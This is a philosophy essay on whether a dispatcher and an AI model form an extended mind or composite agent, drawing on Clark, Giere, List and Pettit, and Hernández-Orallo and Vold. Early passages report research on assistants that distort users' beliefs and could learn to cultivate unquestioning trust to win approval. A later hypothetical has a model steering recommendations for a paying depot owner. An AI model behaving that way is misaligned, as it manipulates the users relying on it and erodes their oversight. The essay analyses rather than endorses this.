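Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Rates of moderate or severe potential ranged from about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle to less than 1% in software development. In 0.018% of conversations, there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant drafted, and then regretted it.

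The summaries paraphrase these users as saying things like "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". This resembles the alienation that Nguyen expects when a trusted part fails. But people don't usually address their memory as "you", so the users may have felt let down by someone else rather than by a part of themselves.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Approval was well below average only in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements, and those signs often included regret. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that an adviser deserves trust, because people who have accepted a falsehood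 don't know that they have.

These ratings also bear on hostile scaffolding. An assistant trained to earn approval could come to encourage unquestioning trust even if nobody intends to exploit its users. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this worry with a model that Anthropic trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, picking the highest-scoring answers had little effect on how common such answers were.

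The study covers one company's product, and some of its authors work for that company. In its own summary, Anthropic describes AI's influence in these personal matters as helpful in the vast majority of cases. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually could not tell whether a user acted on the advice or later regretted it. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

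A more basic limit for the dispatch office is that the rating scheme treats help with technical tasks as harmless to the user's control over their actions, so a dispatcher who obeyed every routing plan would hardly appear in the results. Sharma and colleagues also state that deference is not in itself disempowering. Their low rates don't conflict with the high rates of following in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because Sharma and colleagues count cases where people may lose their own beliefs and values through deference, while Shaw and Nave count wrong answers that people accept.

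### A thousand answers

An invented case illustrates the harm of not questioning. Suppose the freight model gives 1,000 answers, of which 980 are good and 20 would cause harm. A dispatcher who automatically endorses every answer carries out all 20 harmful ones, while a dispatcher who checks every answer and catches 60% of the harmful ones stops 12 and carries out 8.

Now suppose that the dispatcher checks only some of the answers, chosen without regard to how risky they are. If *q* is the proportion checked, the number of harmful answers carried out is

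20 × (1 − 0.6*q*)

This gives 8 when the dispatcher checks everything, 14 when they check half and 20 when they check nothing. The trust condition pushes *q* towards zero, so the dispatcher checks the model less as it comes closer to counting as part of their mind under that condition.

The trust condition allows an occasional check. As a defender of the extended mind could point out, people sometimes doubt their memories, and Clark asks only for endorsement that is "more or less" automatic. But each additional check makes the endorsement less automatic, so checking still conflicts with the condition.

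The largest drawback of checking may be that people reject some good answers. If the careful dispatcher wrongly rejects 5% of the good answers, the dispatcher loses 49 of them to stop 12 harmful ones. The table compares this with the rates at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected the answers they had asked for.

| Rates of rejection | Harmful answers carried out, of 20 | Good answers rejected, of 980 |
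|---|---|---|
| Automatic endorsement | 20 | 0 |
| Careful dispatcher (60% and 5%) | 8 | 49 |
| First experiment (20.2% and 7.3%) | 16 | 72 |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback (20.0% and 12.4%) | 16 | 122 |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback (42.3% and 7.8%) | 12 | 76 |

The rows from the experiments are only illustrations. Half of the chatbot's answers there were wrong, compared with one in fifty here, and rare errors are probably harder to stay alert for than common ones. Still, the experiments show that people can reject answers without checking them well. In the third, participants without payment or feedback rejected wrong answers no more often than correct ones, which is no better than rejecting at random.

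Whether checking pays depends on what each mistake costs. Let H be the cost of carrying out a harmful answer, L the cost of rejecting a good one, and c the cost of making one check. For the careful dispatcher, checking everything is worth it if

12H > 49L + 1,000c

Leaving aside the time it takes, checking is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is a little more than four times as bad as a lost good one. An exhausted driver on a motorway is easily that bad, but a route that is ten minutes too long may not be. At one minute per check, the dispatcher also spends nearly 17 hours to stop 12 harmful answers, or about 83 minutes for each.

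The catch rate may not stay at 60% either, because checking takes knowledge and people may lose knowledge they don't use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they retained. It reports no such decline from calculators and search engines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds the wider evidence mixed. In one study of colonoscopy, the rate at which experienced doctors detected a type of growth without AI help fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine. But only nineteen doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. If the dispatcher's catch rate fell to 40%, checking every answer would still let 12 harmful ones through.

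### Can a model earn unquestioning trust?

One reply is that the dispatcher has options between constant suspicion and blind faith. People earn trust, they earn it for particular things, and others can test from time to time whether they still deserve it. Nguyen's account allows for all three. A climber can examine a rope thoroughly before deciding to stop worrying about it. A patient can trust a doctor about medicine without trusting the doctor's jazz playing. A researcher who studies the failings of human memory can still act without hesitation on a memory of what time an appointment is. Similarly, the dispatcher could use the model without questioning it during the week and review a sample of its answers on Friday.

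Limiting trust to a domain can save much of the work of checking. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 answers involve a driver who is close to the legal limit on hours, and that these include 15 of the 20 harmful answers. A dispatcher who checks only those 200, with the same success rate as before, stops 9 harmful answers and wrongly rejects about 9 good ones. That is three quarters of the harmful answers that checking everything would stop, with a fifth of the work and far fewer good answers rejected. The dispatcher accepts the other 800 unchecked, including 5 harmful ones. But this depends on knowing which kinds of answers are most likely to be harmful, and someone has to learn that by checking widely first.

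Earning the trust takes longer than people might expect. If one answer in fifty is harmful, the chance of finding no harmful answers in a random sample of *n* is 0.98 to the power *n*. For 50 answers, that is 36%, so finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe. The dispatcher would have to review 149 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer, or 249 if they recognise only 60% of the harmful answers they see. A model that gives harmful answers this often should not be trusted, but a dispatcher could easily come to trust it because in most weeks they would see no reason to doubt it.

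A record is also evidence only about the thing that produced it. The climber's rope is the same on every fall, apart from wear, but if the supplier replaces the freight model, the dispatcher's experience with the old version may be weak evidence about the new one, so the tests have to start again. Even then, they won't reveal the overpriced depot unless someone compares the fees.

Periodic testing also does less to protect a driver from a bad answer than to protect the company from a bad model. A Friday review may show that the model has become worse at estimating driving time, but the driver sent out on Tuesday has already gone. Unquestioning trust therefore makes sense where mistakes do little harm or someone can reverse them, as with the order in which the dispatcher returns routine calls. For a plan that could put an exhausted driver on the road, the company should either stop the dispatcher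 from automatically endorsing the model's answer or move the check elsewhere, such as to a load board that blocks any assignment beyond a driver's legal hours.

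## If a pair thinks together, does it also act as one agent?

Suppose a dispatcher and a model pass every test of coupling and trust, and so count as one cognitive system. Showing that they are also one agent takes a further argument:

1. The dispatcher and the model form one cognitive system.
2. That system produces plans, and its plans lead to action.
3. Any cognitive system whose plans lead to action is an agent.
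4. So the dispatcher and the model form one agent.

The third step is doubtful and easy to overlook. A navigation team works out where the ship is, and the ship may turn as a result, but the captain decides where it is going. Similarly, a system can guide action because it serves someone else's goals. The argument works only if one can show that the whole system has goals and makes choices based on them.

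Blomberg finds a claim about the agency of whole systems in Hutchins's work, and quotes a remark by Hollan and Hutchins that institutions may have goals that no individual has. The freight company has such a goal, since it aimed to deliver loads cold and on time long before it had a model. But that would make the company the agent, with the dispatcher and the model as two of its parts.

### The Hubble Space Telescope

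The philosopher of science Ronald Giere (2003), in *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, accepts that thinking can be spread over people and instruments but denies that this creates a new agent. His main example is the Hubble Space Telescope. Its detectors capture light from distant galaxies, computers in orbit and on the ground process the signal, relay satellites carry it, and scientists interpret the images. No group of people could produce the result without the equipment. Giere calls the whole a hybrid of physical, computational and human cultural systems, and holds that the agency in it is still ordinary human agency. Giere (2006) adds that the human components are the only sources of agency in such systems.

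Giere argues from a smaller example. Someone with a desktop computer can multiply two ten-digit numbers far faster than they could alone, so the person and the computer do the multiplication together. But it would be odd to say that the pair remembers the answer, or regrets forgetting it. Giere therefore calls the whole system "cognitive" but uses "knows" and "believes" only for the person. He doesn't think the facts alone force this choice. In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2004), he treats the dispute as mainly about how best to develop a theory of such systems.

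Giere's standard for belonging to a cognitive system is also easy to meet. *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition* discusses a particle accelerator in Indiana that runs on electricity from coal mined in the western United States. The mine makes the results possible but doesn't influence what they are, so it is not part of the system. But the system would extend to Montana if a computer there processed the data. By this standard, a dispatcher who consults the freight model once belongs to the same cognitive system as the model, because its answer affects the plan, yet few people would say that a single question had created a new agent.

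The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina goes further than Giere. She studied physics experiments with hundreds of participants and concluded that the experiment itself had replaced the individual as the one who knows. Giere thinks this assumes that all knowledge needs a knower. People can say that a result "has been scientifically established" without saying who established it, and individuals can then come to know it in the ordinary way.

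### Is this individual thinking after all?

Vaesen, in *Giere’s (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*, argues that Giere can't have it both ways. If only people can know things, distributed cognition turns back into the traditional view, on which instruments supply evidence and people do the thinking. Vaesen divides the telescope's work into four steps:

capture data → send it to Earth → put it in readable form → turn it into knowledge

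He argues that each part of a system must do something different from what the whole does. For example, no single part of a watch keeps time. But if the system's function is to produce knowledge, and only a scientist can turn data into knowledge, then the scientist's step performs the entire function, and the first three steps belong to a separate system that supplies data. Even if the telescope's computers wrote a brilliant report on the age of the universe, on Giere's assumptions nobody would know anything new until a scientist endorsed it.

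The dispatcher's position is similar, since the model's plan is only text until the dispatcher adopts it. If acting on a plan consists only of adopting it, the dispatcher is the only agent, however much of the planning the model did.

However, Vaesen's argument confuses the last step with the whole process. Both end in knowledge, but the scientist starts from data and the whole system starts from starlight. If φ₁ to φ₄ are the four steps and *x* is the light, the whole process is φ₄(φ₃(φ₂(φ₁(*x*)))). That is the same as φ₄ alone only if the first three steps change nothing. So a process can be spread over many parts even when only one of them can complete it, just as a whole team runs a relay but only the last runner finishes it.

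Vaesen also argues, much as Rupert does for the embedded view, that treating the telescope and the scientist as two systems explains just as much with less revision. This objection is harder to answer, and Giere needs to show what his description adds.

Giere's reply, *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound* (2011), rejects the parity principle and argues that Vaesen has misinterpreted it. Vaesen takes the principle to treat people and instruments equally, so that if thinking is spread over both, knowledge should be too. Giere holds that scientific thinking centres on people but is not confined to them.

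The same position is coherent for agency. The dispatcher and the model could plan together while only the dispatcher acts. But a person doesn't necessarily exercise much agency. Giere's rule treats a dispatcher who reads out every plan unchecked the same as one who argues with the model, because both are human. It was also easier to reserve agency for people when the equipment was a telescope, which doesn't propose what to do next.

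### One system for one task

Magnus (2007), in *Distributed Cognition and the Task of Science*, argues that whether something counts as distributed cognition depends on how one describes its task. He proposes two conditions that are together sufficient: the task would count as thinking if a single mind did all of it, and the process that carries it out is not contained in a single organism. Working out 372 × 821 on paper meets both conditions.

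Whether a double-blind drug trial counts as distributed cognition depends on how its task is described. In such a trial, neither the patients nor the people treating them know who is getting the drug. If the task is to find out whether the drug works, the trial is distributed cognition, because a single mind could in principle do that task. If the task is to conduct a double-blind trial, a single mind can't do it, because it can't keep the necessary secrets from itself. Magnus thinks it is best to treat the participants as separate individuals under that second description.

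One mind could plan the trailer swap alone, just as one mind could find out whether the drug works, so the dispatcher and the model count as one system for that task. Checking the model's plan independently is more like running a double-blind trial, because it requires two parties who can reach different conclusions. A company that keeps a person in the office for safety also wants this independent check, and someone who describes the pair as a single system will miss the purpose of the check.

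Magnus's argument also shows why the step from cognitive system to agent needs support. An observer can describe the same pair as a system for planning routes or for training new dispatchers. Both descriptions may be useful, but choosing one doesn't give the pair a goal.

### Otto's robot

In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines a robot to object that extended agents would perform too many actions. Otto programs the robot with the information from his notebook, and it accompanies him to the museum and reminds him where he is going. By Clark and Chalmers's reasoning, the robot now contains some of his beliefs. If stored beliefs can cause behaviour without Otto first bringing them to mind, then the robot's movements seem to be Otto's behaviour.

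A defender could reply that a person's behaviour must involve that person's own body. Gertler thinks this conflicts with the idea that nothing about the skin is special, and it is hard to state the rule so that it excludes the robot but includes an artificial limb. The rule also fails to exclude some movements that nobody would call behaviour. Suppose the robot, because of what Otto programmed into it long ago, hits him on the knee and his leg shoots out. His body moved, and his recorded beliefs and desires caused the movement, but it was a reflex.

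A more capable robot makes the problem worse. Suppose that while Otto is asleep, the robot finds his recorded wish to see the exhibition, looks up the address, plans a trip and goes out to buy a ticket. If Otto told it to do this, he acted when he gave the instruction, just as someone who posts a letter acts at the postbox. But his notebook may also record that he wants to save money and stay at home more. If the robot picked which wish to act on, Otto has not acted, because choosing which desire to act on is a large part of acting.

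Someone can therefore accept that the notebook is part of Otto's mind and still deny that he bought the ticket. Beliefs and desires can cause a movement without making it an action, even when they are all in the head. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on the rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens. The climber's desire and belief caused the man to fall, but the climber did not drop him on purpose.

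In *Overextending the mind?*, Gertler (2007) draws the more radical conclusion that the mind consists only of "occurrent" attitudes and experiences, meaning those a person is having at the time. That excludes Otto's notebook, but also everything Inga remembers and isn't thinking about.

In the dispatch office, the dispatcher reads the model's answer and picks up the telephone before any truck moves, so the dispatcher's occurrent thoughts lead to the action in every version of the example. The case that resembles Otto's robot is a model that assigns trucks by itself. But a dispatcher who never checks the model's answers decided, perhaps months ago, to follow them, and now makes the phone calls without choosing between sending a second driver and waiting for the road to clear.

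### When a group has a view of its own

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) is a leading defence of the view that some groups really are agents. On their account, an agent must have beliefs or something like them, have goals, be able to act on both, and keep its attitudes reasonably consistent. An organised group can meet these conditions, but its attitudes can't always be a simple tally of what its members think.

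Suppose three managers agree to send a second driver if and only if that driver has enough legal hours left and the depot is open.

| | Enough hours? | Depot open? | Send the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it treats members equally and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. The managers can avoid the contradiction by voting on the two conditions and accepting whatever follows. They would then send the driver although two of the three think they shouldn't, and the group would have a view of its own.

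A dispatcher and a model can do something similar. For example, the company might rule that the dispatcher settles questions about drivers and the model settles questions about roads.

| | Enough hours? | Depot reachable in time? | Send the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher alone | Yes | No | No |
| Model alone | No | Yes | No |
| Both, under the company's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Together they send the driver, although neither would have done so alone. So a human and a model can together reach a conclusion that isn't simply either one's, at least if the model's answers can serve as judgements.

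But advice rarely works like this. If the dispatcher can overrule the model about anything, the pair's conclusion is whatever the dispatcher decides, and the pair has no separate view. The same is true if the dispatcher comes to believe the model's answer about the road. The pair's view remains distinct only if the dispatcher still doubts the answer and follows the rule anyway, as a committee member may carry out a decision after voting against it.

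One odd result is also not enough to make the pair an agent. On List and Pettit's account, the pair would have to keep its views consistent over time, so someone or something must notice when Tuesday's plan assumes that the depot is open and Wednesday's assumes that it is closed. If the dispatcher does all of this alone, the dispatcher controls the consistency of the pair's views. The pair itself would control it if the company's procedures required each member to catch the other's inconsistencies and specified how to resolve them.

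### Dividing up an agent's work

A less demanding view requires only that an agent's functions all be present somewhere. An agent needs goals, an awareness of its situation, the ability to plan and a means of acting. One person usually has all four, but separate systems can supply them. A patient wants to get well and takes the pills, while a doctor supplies the diagnosis and the treatment plan. A company has written aims, its board makes plans, and its employees carry them out.

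In the freight office, the dispatcher wants to save the load, knows about the accident and has a telephone. The model supplies the plan. It doesn't need a goal of its own, since planning can mean working out what would help achieve someone else's goal, given a description of the situation. This view therefore fits well with the composite reply.

The view makes it very easy to be part of an agent, though. A lost driver and a passer-by who gives directions have all four functions between them for half a minute. A defender could require the arrangement to last, or require the planner to learn what happened and plan again. Either condition would exclude the passer-by, but the view doesn't specify how long the arrangement must last.

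It also assumes that the functions separate cleanly. If the depot's owner pays the model's supplier for recommendations, as in the earlier example, the planner no longer works only from the dispatcher's goal. The pair then moves the load and enriches the depot, and it isn't clear which is its goal.

### The verdicts on the dispatchers

| Who is the agent? | Single consultation | Daily use with checking | Constant use without checking |
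|---|---|---|---|
| Giere | The dispatcher | The dispatcher | The dispatcher |
| List and Pettit | The dispatcher | The dispatcher, unless a rule divides authority and the pair controls its own views | Probably the dispatcher, acting on the model's plans |
| Divided functions | The pair at most briefly | The pair, though the dispatcher also plans | The pair, most clearly |

All three views can treat the single consultation as a person taking advice. They disagree most about the dispatcher who never checks. On the divided-functions view, this dispatcher and the model are the best example of a composite agent, because the model does nearly all the planning and the dispatcher does all the acting. On List and Pettit's account, they are a poor example, because the pair has no view distinct from the model's and no reliable way to correct itself.

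These verdicts are compatible if they answer different questions. The pair can complete a loop of planning, action and feedback without having attitudes of its own. The composite reply to the answer-only proposal needs only the loop, because a completed loop can put an exhausted driver on the road even if no group agent wanted that. The claim that the pair believes or intends something requires the stronger account.

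*Distributed cognitive agency in virtue epistemology* proposes that whether cognitive agency is individual or spread more widely should depend on the situation. That suits the dispatchers, whose situations vary widely, but someone still has to specify which features of a situation determine the answer.

### A larger person or a third party?

Anyone who concludes that the pair is one agent must also say which agent it is. It could be an extended agent, which is the dispatcher with the model as a new part, or a group agent, which is a third party with the dispatcher and the model as its members. Clark and Chalmers's remark that Otto himself is an extended system suggests an extended agent, with the notebook as part of Otto.

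Keith Harris defends the alternative in *Whose (Extended) Mind Is It, Anyway?*. On his view, the beliefs in Otto's notebook belong to a larger agent, "Otto+", of which Otto is only a part. Harris borrows the case of Otis, who copies a chemistry textbook onto cards and consults them during an exam. If the cards are part of Otis's mind, Otis knows a lot of chemistry, which seems wrong. Harris can say that only the larger agent, Otis+, knows the chemistry. He also points out that a notebook helps Otto cope with Alzheimer's disease but does not cure it, and that nobody thinks a sailor on the *Palau* grows to include the rest of the crew.

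Positing Otis+ solves the problem of who knows the chemistry, but it is less clear that Otis+ or Otto+ is an agent. Otto+ may have beliefs that Otto lacks, but the example gives it no goal that he lacks. Calling Otto+ an agent relies on the same inference from thinking to acting that the freight example puts in doubt.

The choice between an extended agent and a group agent has practical consequences. Suppose the dispatcher has produced excellent plans with the model for a year, then applies for a job at a company that doesn't use one. If the dispatcher is an extended agent, the skill was the dispatcher's own, and the dispatcher loses part of it by leaving the model behind. If the pair is a group agent, the skill belonged to the pair, and the dispatcher may never have had it.

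The two descriptions also differ on what happens when the dispatcher or the model is replaced. If a second dispatcher takes over the same conversation with the model, one extended agent replaces another, whereas a group agent could continue with a new member, as a committee does. If the supplier replaces the model, the extended dispatcher has changed as a person does when their memory changes, while the group has a new member whom the dispatcher may want to get to know before trusting.

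Sharing causes more trouble for extended agents than for group agents. Gertler imagines that Otto and his twin Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, keep one notebook and trust each other's entries completely. If the notebook is part of both minds, the twins share a single belief about the museum's address, rather than two matching ones, and their minds overlap. Three dispatchers who rely on one model might overlap in the same way. It would be easier to describe each dispatcher and the model as a group agent, because one member can belong to three groups, just as one person can sit on three boards.

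Gertler's case of Elsa raises a problem about control. Elsa wants to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs, so she lets a demon she believes is virtuous control her thoughts. The demon is always present, its messages need no decoding, she can't help accepting them, and she agreed to the arrangement in advance. Gertler argues that the demon meets all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions and would therefore be part of Elsa's mind. But when Elsa later wonders whether a demon is controlling her thoughts, she is surely wondering about something outside herself.

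The dispatcher who never checks is in a much milder version of her position. If we describe that dispatcher as an extended agent, the model's influence becomes a kind of self-control. We can instead describe the two as members of a group, and then we can say that one member is dominating the other and that the dispatcher might have reason to object.

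## Do present AI assistants extend their users, or do users extend them?

A model could give a dispatcher exactly the same answers whether it is part of the dispatcher or a colleague. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) gave the first systematic account of this difference in *AI Extenders*. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the body, physical or virtual, that couples with a person to improve or enable thinking, and whose removal takes away at least all of the benefit it gave. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

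Suppose the dispatcher makes 70 good assignments in every 100 before the company buys the model, and 85 with it. The benefit is 15. If the model goes offline a year later and the dispatcher falls back to 70, the whole benefit is gone. If the dispatcher falls to 62, more than the whole benefit is gone, because the dispatcher's own skill has declined. If the dispatcher falls only to 78, part of the benefit has survived as something the dispatcher learned. In general, the definition requires that

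score with the tool − score after losing it ≥ score with the tool − score before having it

which simplifies to

score after losing it ≤ score before having it

So a tool is an extender only if people who lose it do no better than they did before they had it. This test suits a calculator but gives an odd result for advice, because a model that explained its plans clearly enough for the dispatcher to improve would fail, while one that taught nothing would pass. Hernández-Orallo and Vold could reply that a dispatcher who improved this way has internalised 8 points of the benefit and that the other 7 still come from extension.

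They use a compact notation for the different relations, where A is the person and E is the AI system.

| Notation | Meaning | In the dispatch office |
|---|---|---|
| A[E] | E extends A | The dispatcher does the planning, using the model throughout |
| A + E | A and E form a collective | The dispatcher and the model each make a plan and settle the differences |
| A ← E | E replaces A | The model plans, and nobody needs the dispatcher's judgement |
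| AE | A has internalised E | The dispatcher has learned the model's method and no longer needs the model |
| A[∅] | A has lost the extender | The model is offline |

Hernández-Orallo and Vold's main example is translation. If someone has a machine translate a whole novel, they have handed the job over, and the machine is not an extender. But someone who translates with the machine every day learns where it fails, leaves it the easy sentences and corrects the ones that make no sense. This person and the machine together can translate much better than either could alone, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold count as extension.

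Checking is therefore part of what makes the translator an extended one, whereas Clark and Chalmers count automatic endorsement in favour of extension. This reverses the ranking in the dispatch office, where the dispatcher who checks every day is the best example of A[E]. The one who never checks is close to A ← E, except that a person still makes the telephone calls.

### Must an extender lack autonomy?

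Hernández-Orallo and Vold hold that a lack of autonomy is "crucial" for an AI system to count as extending its user rather than collaborating with them. An autonomous system does a whole task by itself, so it either replaces its user or acts as a partner. They think an extender is more like speech recognition, a service that people can build into many tasks and that has no task of its own.

Whether a person and an assistant form an extended person, A[E], or a collective, A + E, affects who owns the work and who is responsible for it. On their account, an extended person should own whatever they create, while the members of a collective would share ownership. An extended person would also plausibly remain responsible for mistakes. They warn that companies could exploit this by using extended people for jobs in which the law forbids an autonomous system.

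But "autonomy" could refer to what a system can do or to the role it has. The freight model can work out a complete plan, and with access to the company's systems it could assign the trucks too. If autonomy means ability, hardly any leading model of late 2026 can be an extender, however modestly people use it. If it means role, the same model could be an extender in one office and replace the dispatcher in another.

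Hernández-Orallo and Vold's other examples support defining an extender by its role. They allow that a parent can extend a child, and that people can extend an AI system. Parents can act on their own, so that ability cannot disqualify something as an extender.

In *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026) object to the 2019 account's assumptions that AI systems extend thinking only insofar as they are not autonomous and that extension always enhances a person's abilities. They distinguish constitutive, complementary and substitutive relations between a person and an AI system. Roughly, the system makes a mental task possible in the first, shares it with the person in the second and takes it over in the third.

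Their objection about enhancement applies if the depot's owner pays for the model's recommendations, because the model may then make the dispatcher's choices worse while being just as closely involved in them. It would be strange if the model stopped being part of the dispatcher's thinking when it became harmful. Hernández-Orallo and Vold do discuss harms, including manipulation and loss of skill, but their definition covers only tools that have some positive effect that could be lost.

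Dropping the autonomy requirement lets an account include present assistants, but it also removes the simplest way to tell an extended person from a team. In *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, Bianchini (2026) calls it urgent to work out what AI extends, what it appropriates and what it replaces. Measures of how closely a person and a system are coupled are not enough for this, because they do not show which extends the other.

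### Digital Andy

*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) asks whether a language model could itself have an extended mind, or at least an extended way of computing. Its test case is Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions as Andy Clark might.

One way to build such a chatbot is to train a model further on a philosopher's writings, as an earlier project did with the works of Daniel Dennett. That changes the model itself. Smart and colleagues left their model, a version of GPT-3.5, as it was and gave it something like Otto's notebook:

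1. They collected 58 of Clark's publications (7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited works), with about 980,000 words in total.
2. They divided the text into 7,931 paragraphs and, separately, into 1,086 longer sections.
3. A second model converted each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers. These work like coordinates, so that pieces with similar meanings are close together.
4. When a user asks a question, an app obtains coordinates for the question and fetches the nearest pieces, either 20 paragraphs or 5 sections.
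5. The app puts these pieces and the question into a single prompt, with an instruction to use the retrieved information, and sends it to the model.
6. The model writes an answer, which the app displays.

Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. Smart and colleagues tried 20 questions with and without it. When asked who Otto was, the model commented on the Germanic origins of the name without retrieval, but described the man with the notebook with it. The size of the text pieces also affected the answers. The chatbot could answer questions about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the app searched by paragraph but not when it searched by section, probably because one mention of a cat has little effect on the coordinates of a long passage.

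Surprisingly, when they turned retrieval off but told the model to answer as Andy Clark, it now identified Otto correctly, and some of its other answers were nearly as good as those with retrieval. The model must have learned about Clark's work in training.

This creates what Smart and colleagues call the redundancy problem. Otto needs his notebook because the address is not in his memory, but much of what the app retrieved was already in the model. They reply with a version of Inga who knows the museum's address and looks it up in a notebook anyway. If the entry guides her as Otto's guides him, her ability to manage without it seems irrelevant. Similarly, many people who multiply 777 by 999 on paper could do it in their heads, but defenders of the extended mind still count the paper as part of the thinking.

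Redundancy would matter if the model ignored the retrieved text, but Smart and colleagues find signs that the model used it. For example, the model connected the "Dark Room Problem" to predictive processing only when it had retrieval. Clark discusses the problem under this theory of the brain. Smart and colleagues judged the answers themselves and had only one answer per question in each condition, so this shows that retrieval sometimes made a difference but is weak evidence about how much it helps in general. They also point out that the redundancy arises only because Clark is well known, and that a database of unpublished papers would avoid it.

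An experienced dispatcher is in a position like Inga's. The dispatcher might have thought of the trailer swap without the model, but that doesn't count against extension if the model's answer shaped the plan. If the dispatcher had already decided on the swap and only glanced at the answer, the model contributed nothing to the plan and so didn't extend the dispatcher's thinking.

The agency problem is harder. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but the model in Digital Andy never starts a search. The app receives the question, searches the database, calls the model and displays the result. Smart and colleagues therefore see no good reason to treat the app as part of the model's extended system rather than the model as part of the app's. They conclude that Digital Andy is not a convincing case of an extended AI system. They note in a footnote that the three of them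 disagree about how much the agency problem matters and that the text gives the lead author's view, so Clark may not share this conclusion.

Starting the search can't be strictly necessary for a memory to count as one's own, because a smell can bring back a memory that the person wasn't looking for. Smart and colleagues allow something similar in their example of George, an imagined helper who fetches information for Otto. If George acts on Otto's requests or anticipates his needs, Otto could still be the one whose mind is extended. The agency problem is better evidence about where the centre of a system is than about whether the system is extended at all.

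The negative verdict also depends on a simple design. In "active" retrieval, the model estimates whether it can answer well from what it learned in training, and starts a search if the estimate is low. Other models can search the web or call a mathematics program without explicit instruction. Smart and colleagues expected such designs to remove the agency problem, and the leading assistants of late 2026 routinely work this way. When one of them starts a search on its own, it resembles Otto more closely than Digital Andy did.

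### Who starts the exchange?

The agency problem also applies to human users. The dispatcher who consults the model once about a stranded trailer is in Otto's position. This dispatcher decides to ask, describes the problem and makes the telephone call. The dispatcher who checks also starts and ends the exchange, and sets further questions by objecting to the model's answers.

The dispatcher who never checks still types first, but it is less clear that this dispatcher sets the question, because "What should I do next?" expresses no view of the problem. If the model replies with a question about how much driving time the second driver has left, the dispatcher looks up the number and types it in, and the model uses it to produce its next question or recommendation. Here the dispatcher supplies the model with information it needs, as the notebook does for Otto.

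A third component may also be at the centre of the system. The company could set up its load board to prompt the model whenever a load is late and show the dispatcher the answer with a confirm button. The load board would then have the same role as Digital Andy's app, because it would get a plan from the model and a click from the dispatcher. An analysis of only the dispatcher and the model would leave out the load board, which would start every exchange.

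Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue in *Transforming Agency* that language models are not autonomous agents, which might seem to rule them out as the centre of an extended system. On their account, an autonomous agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its surroundings. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, and they call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks".

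But directing an exchange requires much less than this kind of autonomy. Even a tax form can determine which figures someone looks up and in what order. The model does more than the form because it bases each question on earlier answers. So even if Barandiaran and Almendros are right about what language models are, a model could still determine what the dispatcher looks up and when.

### People as parts of a machine's process

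Smart, in *Human-Extended Machine Cognition*, takes this reversal seriously. His thesis is that people can sometimes be among the physical parts that carry out a machine's cognitive process. He proposes three criteria:

1. The process is one that people would accept as cognitive.
2. People and technology carry it out together.
3. The technology has the main role in controlling and coordinating it.

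His best example is a system that identifies birds in photographs. When researchers built it, naming a species such as the indigo bunting was hard for machines and for most people, but people could easily see whether a bird had a blue belly or a cone-shaped beak. The system first analyses the photograph, and if its confidence is high enough, it names the species without human help. Otherwise it asks people about particular features, choosing the questions whose answers should be most informative.

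A machine can make that choice by calculating how much uncertainty each question would leave on average. If four species are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A yes-or-no question that divides the species two and two leaves 1 bit. A question that separates one species from the other three leaves an average of ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. If all four species have blue bellies, asking about the belly leaves the full 2 bits. The machine should therefore ask the question that divides the species evenly.

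The people who answer provide something the machine lacks, but they do not choose the questions or see how the system uses their answers. Smart argues that they should count as part of the system because everyone would count an automatic service that gave the same answers. This applies the parity principle to a machine. The argument's familiar weakness is that, although a person can do the same job as a component, someone who does so for ten seconds is still a complete thinker with their own reasons for helping.

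By 2026, AI agents had begun to hire people. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports on RentAHuman, a platform where agents offer to pay people for tasks the agents cannot perform. One person hired through it stood in central Budapest with a sign saying that an AI had given them the job. The tasks are usually brief, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* (2026). RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure doesn't show how many people have done any work, and *Hire a human* describes the platform's success as symbolic for now.

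The Budapest job probably fails Smart's first criterion, because holding up a sign is physical work rather than thinking on anyone's behalf. Some other tasks that RentAHuman suggests, such as inspecting a shop front or choosing between two designs, come closer to meeting it. If an agent were deciding which shop to buy from and paid someone to check whether one looked open, that person's perception and judgement would be part of the agent's decision-making.

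It is less certain that the third criterion is met. An agent may choose the worker and write the task, but people can also post tasks on the platform, and an agent that hires someone may be following its own user's instructions. In that case the process starts with a person, and the worker may be part of a longer chain that extends the user.

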